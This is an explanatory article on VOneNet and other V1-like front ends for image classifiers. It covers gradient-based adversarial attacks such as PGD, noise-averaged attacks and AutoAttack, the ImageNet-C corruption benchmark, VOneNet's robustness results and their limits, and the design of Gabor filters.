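# V1-like front ends such as VOneNet as defenses against adversarial and corrupted images

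## Attacks, corruptions and the primary visual cortex

A V1-like front end is a fixed mathematical model of the primary visual cortex (V1), the first cortical area to process visual input. It replaces the first layers of an image classifier, and the rest of the network is trained on its output. *Simulating a Primary Visual Cortex at the Front of CNNs Improves Robustness* (Dapello, Marques and colleagues, 2020) introduced the best-known example, VOneNet, to address two weaknesses of convolutional neural networks, the family of classifiers that dominated computer vision at the time. Tiny, deliberately chosen changes to an image can make such a network give a wrong label, and ordinary degradation such as noise or blur reduces its accuracy far more than a person's. In the paper's main test, the front end added 18 percentage points to the average of accuracy under attack and accuracy on degraded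 images, but lowered accuracy on clean images by about four points. It is harder to determine whether the resemblance to V1 caused the improvement.

### How an attack turns a gradient into an image

Training a classifier means adjusting its weights to lower a loss, a number that is large when the network gives the correct label a low score. An attacker keeps the weights fixed and changes the image to raise the loss. To choose the changes, the attacker can use the gradient of the loss with respect to the image, which gives the rate at which the loss changes as each pixel value increases. An adversarial perturbation is a small change to the image, found with the gradient or by another method, that makes the network misclassify it.

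In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the whole model, including its weights, and can compute the gradient directly. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), Carlini and colleagues give two reasons to test defenses against such an attacker: nobody can count on keeping a defense algorithm secret, and a model that withstands an attacker with full knowledge also withstands one with partial knowledge, while the reverse does not hold. They do allow a model to hide the random numbers it draws each time it classifies an image, an exception that matters for VOneNet.

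"Small" needs a definition. Existing attacks of this kind measure the size of a change with one of three norms, according to *SoK* (2020), a survey of defenses that come with mathematical guarantees:

- The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single pixel value.
- The L2 norm is the ordinary Euclidean length of the change: the square root of the sum of squares.
- The L1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes.

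The attack radius, usually written ε, is the largest size that the attacker may use.

This example shows one step of an attack on a four-pixel image, x = (0.50, 0.40, 0.60, 0.30), where 0 is black and 1 is white. The classifier computes s = 2x₁ − 3x₂ + x₃ − x₄ and labels the image "cat" if s is positive. Here s = 0.10, so it correctly labels the image "cat". With the usual logistic loss, log(1 + e⁻ˢ), the gradient is about (−0.95, 1.43, −0.48, 0.48), so darkening the first and third pixels and brightening the second and fourth would raise the loss. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) proposed the fast gradient sign method, which keeps only the signs of the gradient and multiplies them by the radius ε. With ε = 0.02, the change is (−0.02, +0.02, −0.02, +0.02), and the new image is (0.48, 0.42, 0.58, 0.32). Now s = −0.04, and the classifier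 no longer labels the image "cat".

That change has an L-infinity size of 0.02, an L2 size of 0.04 and an L1 size of 0.08. With an L2 limit of 0.04, an attacker could lower s by 0.155 instead of 0.14 by changing each pixel in proportion to its gradient. With an L1 limit of 0.08, the best attack changes only the second pixel and lowers s by 0.24. The choice of norm therefore affects how the change is distributed across pixels as well as how large it can be, and a defense that works against small changes to every pixel may not work against a change concentrated in a few.

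Real images are much easier to attack because they have so many pixels. Goodfellow and colleagues pointed out that in a linear model, the effects of small changes to each input add up in proportion to the number of inputs. A color image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. Shifting each of them by 1/255, a single brightness level in an ordinary image file, can move a linear score by about 590 times the average size of a weight. Random shifts of the same size mostly cancel, and would typically move the score by only one or two times the size of a weight. In their experiment on handwritten digits, a linear classifier that told 3s from 7s with 1.6 percent error had 99 percent error after one gradient-sign step of 0.25 per pixel.

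The cancellation also limits how much training on random noise helps. A larger network in the same study misclassified 89.4 percent of attacked digits. Training on attacked images lowered that to 17.9 percent, whereas training on images with random noise of plus or minus ε lowered it only to 86.2 percent. VOneNet also relies on noise, but it adds the noise to the responses of its simulated neurons rather than to the pixels, so this result may not apply to it.

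A single step works perfectly on a linear classifier, whose gradient points the same way everywhere. In a deep network the gradient turns as the image changes, so a stronger attack takes many small steps and computes the gradient afresh at each one. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made projected gradient descent (PGD) the standard method of this type. Its update for the L-infinity norm is

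$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\left(x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}\left(\nabla_{x} L(\theta, x^{t}, y)\right)\right)$$

where x is the original image, xᵗ the image after t steps, y the correct label, θ the network's weights, L the loss and α the step size. S is the set of permitted changes, and Π is the projection, which moves any image that has strayed outside the permitted region back to the nearest point inside it. For the L-infinity norm that simply means clipping. If α were 0.01 in the four-pixel example, three steps would carry every pixel 0.03 away from its starting value, and the projection would return each to 0.02. The L2 and L1 versions rescale the gradient to a fixed length instead of taking signs.

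PGD is not guaranteed to find the worst permitted image, so accuracy under PGD is an upper limit on accuracy under the best possible attack. Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several test images and found that the final losses clustered tightly. From this they conjectured that no other attack relying on gradients alone would do much better. Their experiments used small images and networks without internal randomness, so the conjecture is less well supported for a noisy network on photographs.

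PGD is also used in adversarial training, the main alternative to a V1 front end. At each training step, PGD perturbs the images to maximize the network's loss, and the weights are then adjusted to minimize the loss on those perturbed images. This works well against the kind of attack used in training, but it multiplies the computation required.

### Common corruptions

An attack tests the worst case, but most damage to photographs is unintentional. To test robustness to that kind of damage, Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) introduced ImageNet-C in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*. They used algorithms to apply 15 types of corruption, each at five levels of severity, to the validation images of ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. This produced 75 altered versions of the validation set.

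| Category | Corruption types | Where they occur |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian, shot, impulse | Low light, the discrete nature of light, bit errors |
| Blur | Defocus, frosted glass, motion, zoom | Poor focus, textured windows, a moving camera |
| Weather | Snow, frost, fog, brightness | Outdoor conditions and changing daylight |
| Digital | Contrast, elastic transformation, pixelation, JPEG compression | Lighting, stretching, enlargement and file compression |

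Hendrycks and Dietterich define corruption robustness and adversarial robustness with different formulas. Corruption robustness is the network's expected accuracy on c(x), where the corruption c and the image x are drawn at random. Adversarial robustness replaces the average over corruptions with a minimum over all perturbations below a given size limit, and the perturbation may depend on the network. Neither kind of robustness guarantees the other. A network can do well on average over fog and blur even if an attacker can always find a perturbation that fools it, and a network trained against attacks can do poorly in fog.

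The benchmark's rules forbid training on its images, because it is meant to test how a network handles corruptions it has not encountered before. The distributed files are lightly compressed JPEGs, so an image meant to have only Gaussian noise also has some compression artifacts.

Scores on ImageNet-C are best read alongside accuracy on clean images, because they partly reflect it. Hendrycks and Dietterich divided each network's errors by those of AlexNet, a network from 2012, which therefore scores 100. ResNet-50, a much deeper network, scored 76.7, where lower is better, but its error on clean images was also far lower, at 23.9 percent against AlexNet's 43.5. When they counted only the extra errors that corruption caused, the ResNet family showed almost no improvement over AlexNet. Dapello and colleagues report plain accuracy averaged over the corruptions, which also combines general accuracy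 with robustness to corruption.

Training on full-size ImageNet takes a lot of computation, and some later work on V1 front ends uses a smaller counterpart. Tiny ImageNet has 200 categories, each with 500 training images of 64 by 64 pixels. Tiny ImageNet-C applies the same 15 corruptions at the same five severities to its validation images. *Explicitly Modeling Pre-Cortical Vision with a Neuro-Inspired Front-End Improves CNN Robustness* (2024), which extends the front end to the stages of vision before the cortex, uses both datasets. *Explaining V1 Properties with a Biologically Constrained Deep Learning Architecture* (2023) points out that downscaling ImageNet-C instead could alter the corruptions and bias the test. Fine noise, for example, partly averages out when several pixels merge into one.

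### What V1 neurons do

A neuron in V1 responds to light in only a small patch of the visual field, its receptive field. Within that patch, it fires most for an edge or a set of stripes at a particular orientation, and less as the pattern turns away from that orientation. It also prefers a certain fineness of pattern, measured as spatial frequency, the number of light-dark cycles per degree of visual angle. Different neurons prefer different orientations and frequencies, and together they cover the range at each point of the visual field.

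A digital image has no inherent size in degrees of visual angle, so researchers have to assign one. Dapello and colleagues treat the input as spanning 8 degrees, so an image 224 pixels wide has 28 pixels per degree, and a pattern of 2 cycles per degree repeats every 14 pixels. A different span would give the same pattern a different frequency, so comparisons between a network and a monkey's V1 depend on this choice.

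In work published in 1962, David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel distinguished two types of neuron by recording from the visual cortex of cats. A simple cell has separate zones within its receptive field, some excited by light and others by dark, so its response depends on exactly where an edge falls. A complex cell is also selective for orientation, but it responds to an edge at the right angle almost anywhere in its receptive field. Researchers once thought of simple cells as mainly an intermediate stage on the way to complex cells. Simple cells now appear to supply most of V1's output to the next visual area, V2, and Dapello and colleagues give this as their reason for passing both types of response to the rest of the network.

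V1 neurons are also unreliable. When a monkey sees the same image many times, a given neuron fires a different number of spikes (brief electrical pulses) each time. The variance of the spike count is roughly equal to its mean, as in a Poisson process. Stronger responses therefore vary more in absolute terms but less relative to their mean. For example, a neuron that averages 4 spikes has a standard deviation of about 2, while one that averages 16 has a standard deviation of about 4.

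The linear-nonlinear-Poisson model combines these facts in three steps. The linear step multiplies the image patch by a filter and sums the result, which measures how well the patch matches the neuron's preferred pattern. The nonlinear step turns that sum into a firing rate, which cannot be negative. The Poisson step draws a random spike count from a Poisson distribution with that rate as its mean. VOneNet follows the same order. Its linear step uses Gabor filters (striped patches that fade out towards their edges), its nonlinear step applies separate rules for simple and complex cells, and its last step adds a continuous approximation to Poisson noise.

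This model of V1 is old and deliberately simple. Among other things, it omits divisive normalization, in which the activity of a group of neurons scales down each member's response, and the influence of the scene outside a neuron's receptive field. Dapello and colleagues suggest both as possible improvements to the front end.

### The correlation that motivated VOneNet

Before building VOneNet, Dapello and colleagues asked whether existing networks that resemble V1 more closely also resist attacks better. They collected 30 networks, ranging from AlexNet to several modern designs. Most had ordinary ImageNet training, but three were adversarially trained ResNet50 models.

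The neural data came from an earlier experiment that recorded the responses of 102 individual V1 neurons in macaque monkeys to 450 images of naturalistic textures and noise, each 4 degrees across. For every network, the researchers fitted a linear regression that predicted each neuron's response from the activity of the network's units, and tested it on images left out of the fit. They measured each network's resemblance to V1 by the explained variance, the share of the variation in neural responses that the regression predicted.

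To measure robustness, the researchers averaged accuracy under three PGD attacks, with radii of 1/1020 in L-infinity, 0.15 in L2 and 40 in L1. These attacks are extremely weak. The first can change a pixel value by at most a quarter of one brightness level, which rounding would remove in an ordinary 8-bit image file. The researchers chose such small radii because much larger ones reduce the accuracy of all normally trained networks to near zero, leaving too little variation to detect a correlation.

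Across the 30 networks, accuracy under attack correlated with explained variance in V1 responses (r = 0.85). Dividing accuracy under attack by accuracy on clean images raised the correlation to 0.94, so differences in clean accuracy did not account for it. The three adversarially trained networks contributed a good deal to the correlation, as they were the most robust and explained V1 best. Without them, shared variance fell from about 72 percent to 53 percent, but the correlation was still substantial at 0.73.

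The result also held when Kong, Margalit and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing neural network robustness improves match to macaque V1 eigenspectrum*, repeated the comparison with 40 networks and recordings from 166 other macaque V1 neurons. They found a correlation of 0.772. Fourteen of their networks were trained for robustness in some way, so the result does not depend on three unusual models.

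None of this shows that imitating V1 makes a network robust, because robustness could instead make a network resemble V1. Adversarial training uses no neural data, yet Kong and colleagues found that adversarially trained versions of ResNet-50 and ResNet-18 predicted V1 responses better than the ordinary versions did.

A third factor, lower sensitivity to fine detail, might also make a network both more robust and better at predicting V1 responses, whatever else it had in common with a brain. Kong and colleagues measured which spatial frequencies the units in each network preferred, and found far more units tuned to very fine patterns than in macaque V1. Across their 40 networks, those with a more V1-like distribution of preferred frequencies predicted V1 responses better (R = 0.663) and tended to be more robust (R = 0.544). The evidence for this factor is suggestive at best. The robust version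 of ResNet-50 matched V1's frequencies better than the ordinary version (0.817 versus 0.763), but the difference was smaller for ResNet-18 (0.790 versus 0.771), and the standard deviations were about 0.03 to 0.04.

VOneNet is the hardest case to reconcile with a simple link between how well a model explains V1 responses and how robust it is. Dapello and colleagues report that versions with and without the simulated neural noise explain V1 responses about equally well but differ markedly in robustness, and they say that the relationship is "far from resolved". The two versions probably score alike because explained variance measures how well a model predicts a neuron's response to each image, and hardly reflects how much that response varies when the same image is shown again. A model can therefore match another's score while lacking this variability, which is a basic property of real V1 neurons.

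A stronger test is to build V1's properties into a network and see whether it becomes more robust. Li and colleagues did something similar in 2019, when they made a network's internal responses more like those of mouse V1 and so made it more robust on small grayscale images. That method makes it hard to tell which property of V1 helped. A front end made of separable parts makes this easier, because researchers can remove the parts one at a time.

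### From image to label in a VOneNet

To make VOneResNet50, the version of VOneNet that most studies use, Dapello and colleagues removed the first block of a ResNet50. This block consists of a convolution (a bank of small filters that the network applies at every position), a normalization step, a nonlinearity and a pooling step that reduces the resolution. The block turns a color image of 224 by 224 pixels into a grid of 56 by 56 positions with 64 numbers, or channels, at each.

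Their replacement, the VOneBlock, outputs the same 56 by 56 grid but with 512 channels, 256 for simple cells and 256 for complex cells. Each channel is one type of model neuron, with its own orientation, spatial frequency and receptive-field size, repeated across the image. The block applies its filters, then the simple-cell or complex-cell rule, and then adds the noise. Its output has about 1.6 million values, more than ten times as many as the input image.

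The rest of ResNet50 takes 64 channels as input, so a transition layer reduces the 512 channels to 64. This layer is a 1 by 1 convolution with 32,768 weights. Each output channel is a weighted sum of the 512 input channels at the same grid position, so the layer doesn't combine information from neighboring positions. The remaining layers, called the back end, are those of an ordinary ResNet50 and output one score for each of the 1,000 ImageNet labels.

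The filters and cell rules in the VOneBlock stay fixed during training. Dapello and colleagues drew the filter settings at random, once for each model, largely from published measurements of V1 neurons. The noise also follows a fixed rule, but the model draws new values every time it processes an image, in both training and use. Training adjusts only the transition layer and the back end. It follows the standard procedure for such networks and makes 70 passes through clean, labeled ImageNet photographs. It includes no attacked or artificially corrupted images, so any robustness that results comes from the front end and from what the later layers learn from its noisy output.

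Freezing the VOneBlock's weights does not protect the model from a white-box attacker. Gradients still pass through every stage of the block, so PGD can compute how each pixel affects the loss, just as it can in an unmodified network. The designers chose continuous noise partly because whole-number spike counts would have blocked the gradient and made the model look more robust than it is.

Dapello and colleagues made the same swap in AlexNet and CORnet-S. CORnet-S is a recurrent network that already had a group of layers assigned to V1, and they removed that whole group. In each case the swap changes several things at once. The new filters are much larger (25 pixels across, against 7 in ResNet50), there are eight times as many channels as in ResNet50's first block, the weights are no longer trained, and noise is added. Any of these changes could make the network more robust than the original,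 and only some of them have much to do with V1.

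## How much a V1 front end helps against white-box attacks

Dapello and colleagues compared VOneResNet50 with three other versions of ResNet50. One was trained normally, and another was trained adversarially with an L-infinity radius of 4/255. The third had the best published results on ImageNet-C at the time. It was trained on photographs with noise from a generator trained to make the network misclassify them, and on Stylized ImageNet, in which objects keep their shapes but take on the textures of paintings. The table gives the percentage of images that each network labeled correctly.

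| Model | Clean images | White-box attacks | Common corruptions | Perturbation mean | Overall mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 75.6 | 16.4 | 38.8 | 27.6 | 43.6 |
| VOneResNet50 | 71.7 | 51.1 | 40.0 | 45.6 | 54.3 |
| Adversarial training at 4/255 | 62.4 | 52.3 | 32.3 | 42.3 | 49.0 |
| Adversarial noise with Stylized ImageNet | 74.1 | 17.3 | 52.6 | 34.9 | 48.0 |

The white-box column averages six PGD attacks. The perturbation mean is the average of the white-box and corruption columns, and the overall mean also includes clean images. The figures for ResNet50 and VOneResNet50 are averages over three training runs, whose results differed little. The other two rows each describe a single network that another group trained.

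The abstract of the VOneNet paper reports an improvement of 18% over the base networks and 3% over the best earlier defenses. These are percentage-point differences in the perturbation mean, which was 45.6 for VOneNet, 27.6 for the base networks and 42.3 for the best earlier defense. Almost all of the 18-point gain comes from higher accuracy under white-box attacks, which rose by 34.7 points and contributes about 17.4 points to the gain. Accuracy on corrupted images rose by only 1.2 points and contributes about 0.6.

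VOneResNet50's three-point lead over the adversarially trained network comes entirely from the corruptions. On the attacks alone, the adversarially trained network was slightly more accurate, at 52.3 percent compared with 51.1 percent for VOneResNet50. It also kept 84 percent of its clean accuracy under attack, compared with 71 percent for VOneResNet50 and 22 percent for ResNet50, but its clean accuracy was much lower.

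Training on noise and stylized photographs raised accuracy under attack only from 16.4 to 17.3 percent. Goodfellow and colleagues had earlier found something similar for training on random pixel noise. VOneResNet50 also trains with noise but resists attacks better, which suggests that where the noise enters the network matters.

VOneResNet50 also avoids the extra computation of generating attacks during training. Dapello, Feather and colleagues (2021), in *Neural Population Geometry Reveals the Role of Stochasticity in Robust Perception*, report training times for speech-recognition networks built on ResNet50. Adversarial training with five attack steps took about 114 hours on eight GPUs, while ordinary training and training with internal noise each took about 18 hours.

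### Accuracy by attack and radius

The 51.1 percent average covers a wide range of results. Dapello and colleagues used two radii for each of the three norms, the larger four times the smaller. To make the radii comparable, the third column below shows how much each would change every color value if the perturbation were spread evenly across a 224 by 224 image. The unit is one step on the 256-level brightness scale of an 8-bit file.

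| Norm | Radius | Even change per color value, in brightness levels | VOneResNet50 accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity | 1/1020 | 0.25 | 61.9 |
| L-infinity | 1/255 | 1 | 30.3 |
| L2 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 65.3 |
| L2 | 0.6 | 0.39 | 44.3 |
| L1 | 40 | 0.07 | 64.2 |
| L1 | 160 | 0.27 | 40.4 |

These changes are very small, although an L2 or L1 attack can concentrate its budget on a few pixels. Dapello and colleagues note that many of the perturbations would not change what a monitor displays, and that people can barely perceive the stronger ones. The benchmark therefore measures whether a network makes mistakes on images extremely close to a clean one. An attacker who can alter the image by several brightness levels has no reason to stay within these limits.

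On the three stronger attacks, VOneResNet50 averages 38 percent accuracy, while ordinary ResNet50 falls nearly to chance, which is 0.1 percent with 1,000 labels. On the three weaker attacks, VOneResNet50 averages about 64 percent, roughly twice ResNet50's estimated 30 percent. That estimate comes from ResNet50's overall average of 16.4 percent, almost all of which must come from the weaker attacks.

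The near tie with adversarial training is an average over six attacks, and the comparison differs between the weaker and stronger ones. VOneResNet50 scores higher on the weaker L2 and L1 attacks than the adversarially trained network does on clean images (62.4 percent), so it must be ahead on those attacks. To average 52.3 percent over all six, the adversarially trained network must score about 42 percent or more on the three stronger attacks, compared with 38 percent for VOneResNet50. Dapello and colleagues report that VOneResNet50 did better over a considerable range of radii, most clearly in the L1 norm. The adversarially trained network was trained only against L-infinity attacks, whereas the front end is not designed for any particular norm.

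The choice of comparison model also favored VOneResNet50. Dapello and colleagues chose the model with the best combined score from three adversarially trained ResNet50s, which had training radii of 4/255 and 8/255 in L-infinity and 3 in L2. Its training radius was 4 to 16 times the L-infinity radii used in the test. A network trained against attacks of 1/255 would probably lose less clean accuracy and score higher on this benchmark.

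White-box attacks reduce VOneResNet50 to nearly chance accuracy at radii of 4/255 in L-infinity, 2.4 in L2 and 640 in L1, each four times the radius that does the same to ResNet50. Dapello and colleagues observed roughly the same factor at other accuracy levels. These larger perturbations are still small by the usual standards of the field.

The usual test on ImageNet uses a radius of 4/255. *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* (2024) takes this radius from RobustBench, a public leaderboard for defenses, and *When Adversarial Training Meets Vision Transformers* (2022) describes it as the most popular setting. The 2022 paper claimed a record accuracy of 38.6 percent under attack at that radius, and adversarially trained models have since passed 50 percent. VOneResNet50 is competitive with adversarial training only at much smaller radii.

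### Results with other networks

The front end also made the other two networks that Dapello and colleagues tried, CORnet-S and AlexNet, more accurate under both the weaker and the stronger attacks, while largely preserving their accuracy on clean images. Without it, the stronger attacks reduced both networks' accuracy nearly to chance, as they did with ResNet50.

The researchers slightly modified a common version of AlexNet for the comparison, because the layers that the VOneBlock replaces shrink the image eightfold in each direction, while the VOneBlock shrinks it only fourfold. They moved part of the shrinking to a later layer. All three networks are convolutional and date from before 2020, so the results are weak evidence about newer designs such as vision transformers.

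The VOneBlock's extra channels cannot explain the gain against white-box attacks, although earlier work had linked wider networks to greater robustness. The researchers trained versions of VOneResNet50 with between 64 and 1,024 channels. Accuracy on clean and corrupted images rose with the number of channels, but white-box accuracy was highest with 64 and 128. They chose 512 as a compromise, accepting lower white-box accuracy for better results on clean and corrupted images.

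### How to attack a model that contains noise

VOneResNet50 draws new noise on every pass, so the same image gives a different loss and gradient each time. An attack that ignores this may fail even when there are changes to the image that would make the model misclassify it. Dapello and colleagues adapted PGD to the noise in two ways.

They first made sure that the gradient could pass through the noise. If a unit's response without noise is R, the noise layer outputs a random value from a normal distribution with mean R and variance R. A program can produce the same distribution by drawing a number z from a standard normal distribution, independently of the image, and then computing

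$$R_s = R + \sqrt{R}\,z$$

For a given z, the output is an ordinary smooth function of R, and its derivative is

$$\frac{dR_s}{dR} = 1 + \frac{z}{2\sqrt{R}}$$

This reparameterization trick lets the attacker compute an exact gradient with respect to the pixels for any particular draw of noise.

The derivative can still vary widely from one noise draw to the next. When R is 0.25, for example, the derivative is 1.8 if z is 0.8 and 0.2 if z is −0.8. The unit's apparent influence on the loss thus differs ninefold between two equally likely draws, and the attacker does not know which noise the model will use when it classifies the finished image.

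The solution was to average over several draws. At each PGD step, the researchers computed

$$g^{t} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y; z_i)$$

where zᵢ stands for the i-th draw of all the noise in the model and k is the number of draws. They then used gᵗ in place of the single gradient in the PGD update. The random error in such an average shrinks with the square root of k, so the 10 draws they used make it about three times smaller. The same method had already broken Stochastic Activation Pruning, an earlier defense that randomly switched off units in a network.

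Each attack took 64 steps of 1/32 of the radius, so it could travel up to twice the radius. At 10 gradients per step, each attack used 640 gradients per image. The researchers ran all six attacks on the same 5,000 images from the ImageNet validation set, which required about 19 million gradients for each noisy model.

Averaging 10 gradients per step instead of using one made the attack somewhat stronger, lowering VOneResNet50's mean accuracy from 52.8 to 51.1 percent. Most of the difference came from the L-infinity attack at 1/255, where accuracy fell from 36.4 to 30.3 percent. Averaging made no measurable difference on the weaker L2 attack.

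The L2 and L1 figures may overstate robustness more than the L-infinity figures do. Dapello and colleagues acknowledge that other attacks are better than PGD at finding the smallest harmful change in these norms, but those attacks can need thousands of steps per image. They are also hard to tune for a noisy model, whose predicted label may change with each draw of the noise when an image is close to the boundary between two labels. The L1 version of PGD is also weak because it rescales the whole gradient instead of concentrating the change on the most influential pixels. In the earlier four-pixel example, one such step of size 0.08 would lower the score by 0.17, whereas the best change of that size lowers it by 0.24.

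VOneResNet50 classifies an image in a single pass with one draw of noise, which also affects how to interpret the accuracy figures. Accuracy would be lower against an attacker who can submit the same altered image many times, because each submission gets a new draw and one wrong answer may be enough. An attacker with only one attempt cannot choose a favorable draw.

### Checks on the attack

Many published defenses appeared to work only because the attacks used to test them were badly tuned. Dapello and colleagues therefore ran several checks to see whether a better attack would overturn their result.

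An effective attack should reduce accuracy to zero as its radius grows, and should reduce accuracy further as it takes more steps. The attacks on VOneResNet50 did both, though the effect of extra steps generally leveled off after about 32. If the model's noise had blocked the gradients completely, larger radii would have reduced accuracy much less.

Next, they tuned the L-infinity attack at 1/255 on 500 images, varying the step size and the number of gradient samples. The best step size was 1/8 of the radius, four times the step size in the main attack. With that setting, using more than 16 samples barely lowered accuracy further. At 128 samples, accuracy was 26.0 percent, down from 29.15 percent before tuning, while ordinary ResNet50 scored 0.8 percent. Raising the number of steps to 1,000, with 16 samples at each, lowered accuracy by only another 0.5 points. Restarting the attack from 5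 to 10 random points did not improve on the best settings.

The last check used a different kind of attack, Brendel-Bethge, which starts from an image that the network already gets wrong and moves along the boundary between right and wrong answers to find the point closest to the original. The attack needs a fixed boundary, so the researchers switched off the noise both during the attack and when the network classified the result. They started it from 500 successful PGD images with a radius of 8/255. At radii of 1/1020 and 1/255, the network's accuracy was nearly the same as under well-tuned PGD.

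These checks make it unlikely that the advantage over ResNet50 comes from too few attack steps, an unlucky starting point or too little averaging. A gap of about 25 points remained at 1/255 after considerable tuning. The Brendel-Bethge result suggests that PGD misses few nearby adversarial examples in the version without active noise, which still keeps more than half of the robustness gain.

VOneResNet50's small lead over adversarial training on the perturbation mean is less secure. If similar tuning lowered all six attack scores by the same three points, the lead would shrink from 3.3 to about 1.7 points. The actual effect could be smaller, because averaging made little difference at the weaker radii, or larger, because the researchers tuned only one of the six attacks this way.

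The checks also left some kinds of attack untested. All of the attacks on the noisy model were forms of PGD, and the researchers used the one other method only with the noise off. They did not report an attack that works without gradients, or one that builds its altered images on another network and transfers them to VOneResNet50. Both kinds of attack can reveal a defense whose gradients are misleading. The researchers also did not design a new loss or attack specifically for the VOneBlock.

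This matters more for a defense that contains noise. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) warn that noise-based defenses often get most of their apparent robustness from obfuscated gradients, which hinder gradient-based attacks but leave the model open to stronger ones. Researchers commonly look for five warning signs of this problem, including accuracy that does not fall as the attack's radius or number of steps grows. Popovic and colleagues do not think the absence of these signs is enough to show that a defense works.

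A more recent case shows that even a careful evaluation can badly overestimate a defense's robustness. *Evaluating the Robustness of the “Ensemble Everything Everywhere” Defense* (2024) examined a defense that seemed free of misleading gradients, because large attacks succeeded and produced changes that made sense to a human viewer. The defense had also done well against a strong standard set of attacks. An attack designed specifically for it then cut its accuracy to 11 percent on CIFAR-10 and 14 percent on CIFAR-100, two collections of small images. VOneNet's original checks were similar, though this case doesn't show that VOneNet has the same flaw.

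### Later attacks on VOneNets

Several of the original researchers attacked the released VOneResNet50 again in 2021. Dapello, Feather and colleagues used L-infinity PGD on 5,000 ImageNet images, with 64 steps, a step size of 1/8 of the radius and eight gradient samples per step. Accuracy again fell smoothly to zero as the radius grew. One gradient step worked better than a random change, and many steps generally worked better still, so the gradients contained useful information. More gradient samples or random starting points had no significant effect. These results confirm the earlier finding, but the method was almost identical, so they add little evidence about other kinds of attack.

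Machiraju, Choung and colleagues at the Swiss university EPFL ran a more independent test in *Empirical Advocacy of Bio-inspired Models for Robust Image Recognition* (2022). They tested VOneNet on ImageNet and three other biologically inspired models on CIFAR-10. They compared each with an ordinary version of the same network and with versions adversarially trained at 4/255 and 8/255. They attacked the networks with APGD, a form of PGD that adjusts its own step size, at L-infinity radii of 0.25/255, 1/255, 4/255 and 8/255. The two smallest are the radii Dapello and colleagues had used.

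At the two small radii, the biologically inspired models performed about as well as the adversarially trained ones, and sometimes better, while the ordinary networks lost most of their accuracy. At 4/255 and 8/255, the biologically inspired models fell behind. This supports the original pattern for VOneNet, including its failure at the standard radius. Machiraju and colleagues also used stronger attacks than some earlier ones, and measured accuracies at least 3 percent below the published figures, with a particularly large drop for a network that uses feedback connections.

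APGD is only one part of AutoAttack, now a standard test, which Croce and Hein introduced in *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020). It combines four attacks: two versions of APGD with different losses, an attack that searches for the smallest harmful change, and Square Attack, which needs no gradients. A defense fails on an image if any of the four succeeds. When Croce and Hein tested published defenses, accuracy under AutoAttack was lower than the original papers had reported in all but one case. The difference was more than 10 percentage points in 13 of 49 cases and more than 30 in 8.

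If AutoAttack lowered VOneResNet50's accuracy at 1/255 by 10 points, the network would still be far ahead of ResNet50, but a 30-point drop would erase its advantage. The APGD results of Machiraju and colleagues make a drop that large less likely, but they do not cover Square Attack or attacks with a different loss, which might lower accuracy further.

The standard version of AutoAttack is also poorly suited to a model whose output changes from one pass to the next. AutoAttack has a separate version for random models, which runs APGD with gradients averaged over many draws. *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* tested randomized groups of networks with that version, Square Attack, and attacks that transfer from one model to another. The same combination would cover most of the gaps in the original VOneNet checks.

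In *Wavelets Beat Monkeys at Adversarial Robustness* (2023), Su and Kempe found the VOneBlock "only slightly robust under standard attack settings" on CIFAR-10. The usual L-infinity radius for that dataset is 8/255, eight times the largest in the original VOneNet benchmark, so a poor result there is consistent with a real but small gain on ImageNet.

### Combining the front end with adversarial training

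A network could use both a V1 front end and adversarial training, because the front end changes the network's design while adversarial training changes the images it learns from. Dapello and colleagues suggested that the gains might add together but did not test this.

Their own benchmark would leave little room to measure a benefit from adding the front end to an adversarially trained network. The adversarially trained ResNet50 scores 52.3 percent under attack and 62.4 percent on clean images, so a front end could add at most about 10 points unless it also raised clean accuracy. With ordinary training, it lowered clean accuracy by about four points. A combined network might still be useful if the front end recovered some of the accuracy that adversarial training loses on corrupted images, or improved robustness to L2 and L1 attacks.

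Testing the two methods together would be more informative at 4/255, where adversarial training works and the front end alone does not. The noise may hide only changes that are small compared with its own effect on the units. If so, it would add little at a radius where VOneResNet50 already fails. Adversarial training might instead train the later layers to make better use of the front end's output at larger radii. The separate results for the two methods do not show which is more likely.

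## The Gabor filter bank

The first stage of the VOneBlock is a bank of Gabor filters, which performs the linear step of the V1 model. The weights in each filter form a patch of light and dark stripes. A filter's response is large and positive where light and dark areas of the image line up with the filter's light and dark stripes, and large and negative where light areas line up with dark stripes and dark areas with light ones. The response is closer to zero where the image has stripes at a different angle.

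Mathematically, a Gabor filter is a wave multiplied by a bell-shaped envelope:

$$G(x,y)=\frac{1}{2\pi\sigma_x\sigma_y}\exp\left[-\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{x_r^2}{\sigma_x^2}+\frac{y_r^2}{\sigma_y^2}\right)\right]\cos\left(2\pi f x_r+\varphi\right)$$

$$x_r=x\cos\theta+y\sin\theta,\qquad y_r=-x\sin\theta+y\cos\theta$$

Here x and y give the position relative to the filter's center. The rotated coordinate x_r runs across the stripes, and y_r runs along them. Five numbers define a filter:

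- The orientation θ sets the angle of the stripes.
- The spatial frequency f sets how closely the stripes follow one another.
- The phase φ slides the stripes under the envelope. At 0 degrees, a light stripe lies at the center. At 90 degrees, the center falls on the border between light and dark, which makes the filter respond best to edges.
- The widths nₓ and n_y set the size of the envelope across and along the stripes. They count cycles of the wave, so the standard deviations of the envelope are σₓ = nₓ/f and σ_y = n_y/f.

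Because the widths are in cycles, raising the frequency shrinks the whole filter and leaves the number of visible stripes unchanged. At a given frequency, a filter with more stripes responds to a narrower range of frequencies. The filter's response to gratings of different frequencies follows a bell curve around f, with a standard deviation of f/(2πnₓ). When f is 2 cycles per degree, the standard deviation is 0.64 cycles per degree for an nₓ of 0.5 and 1.27 for an nₓ of 0.25.

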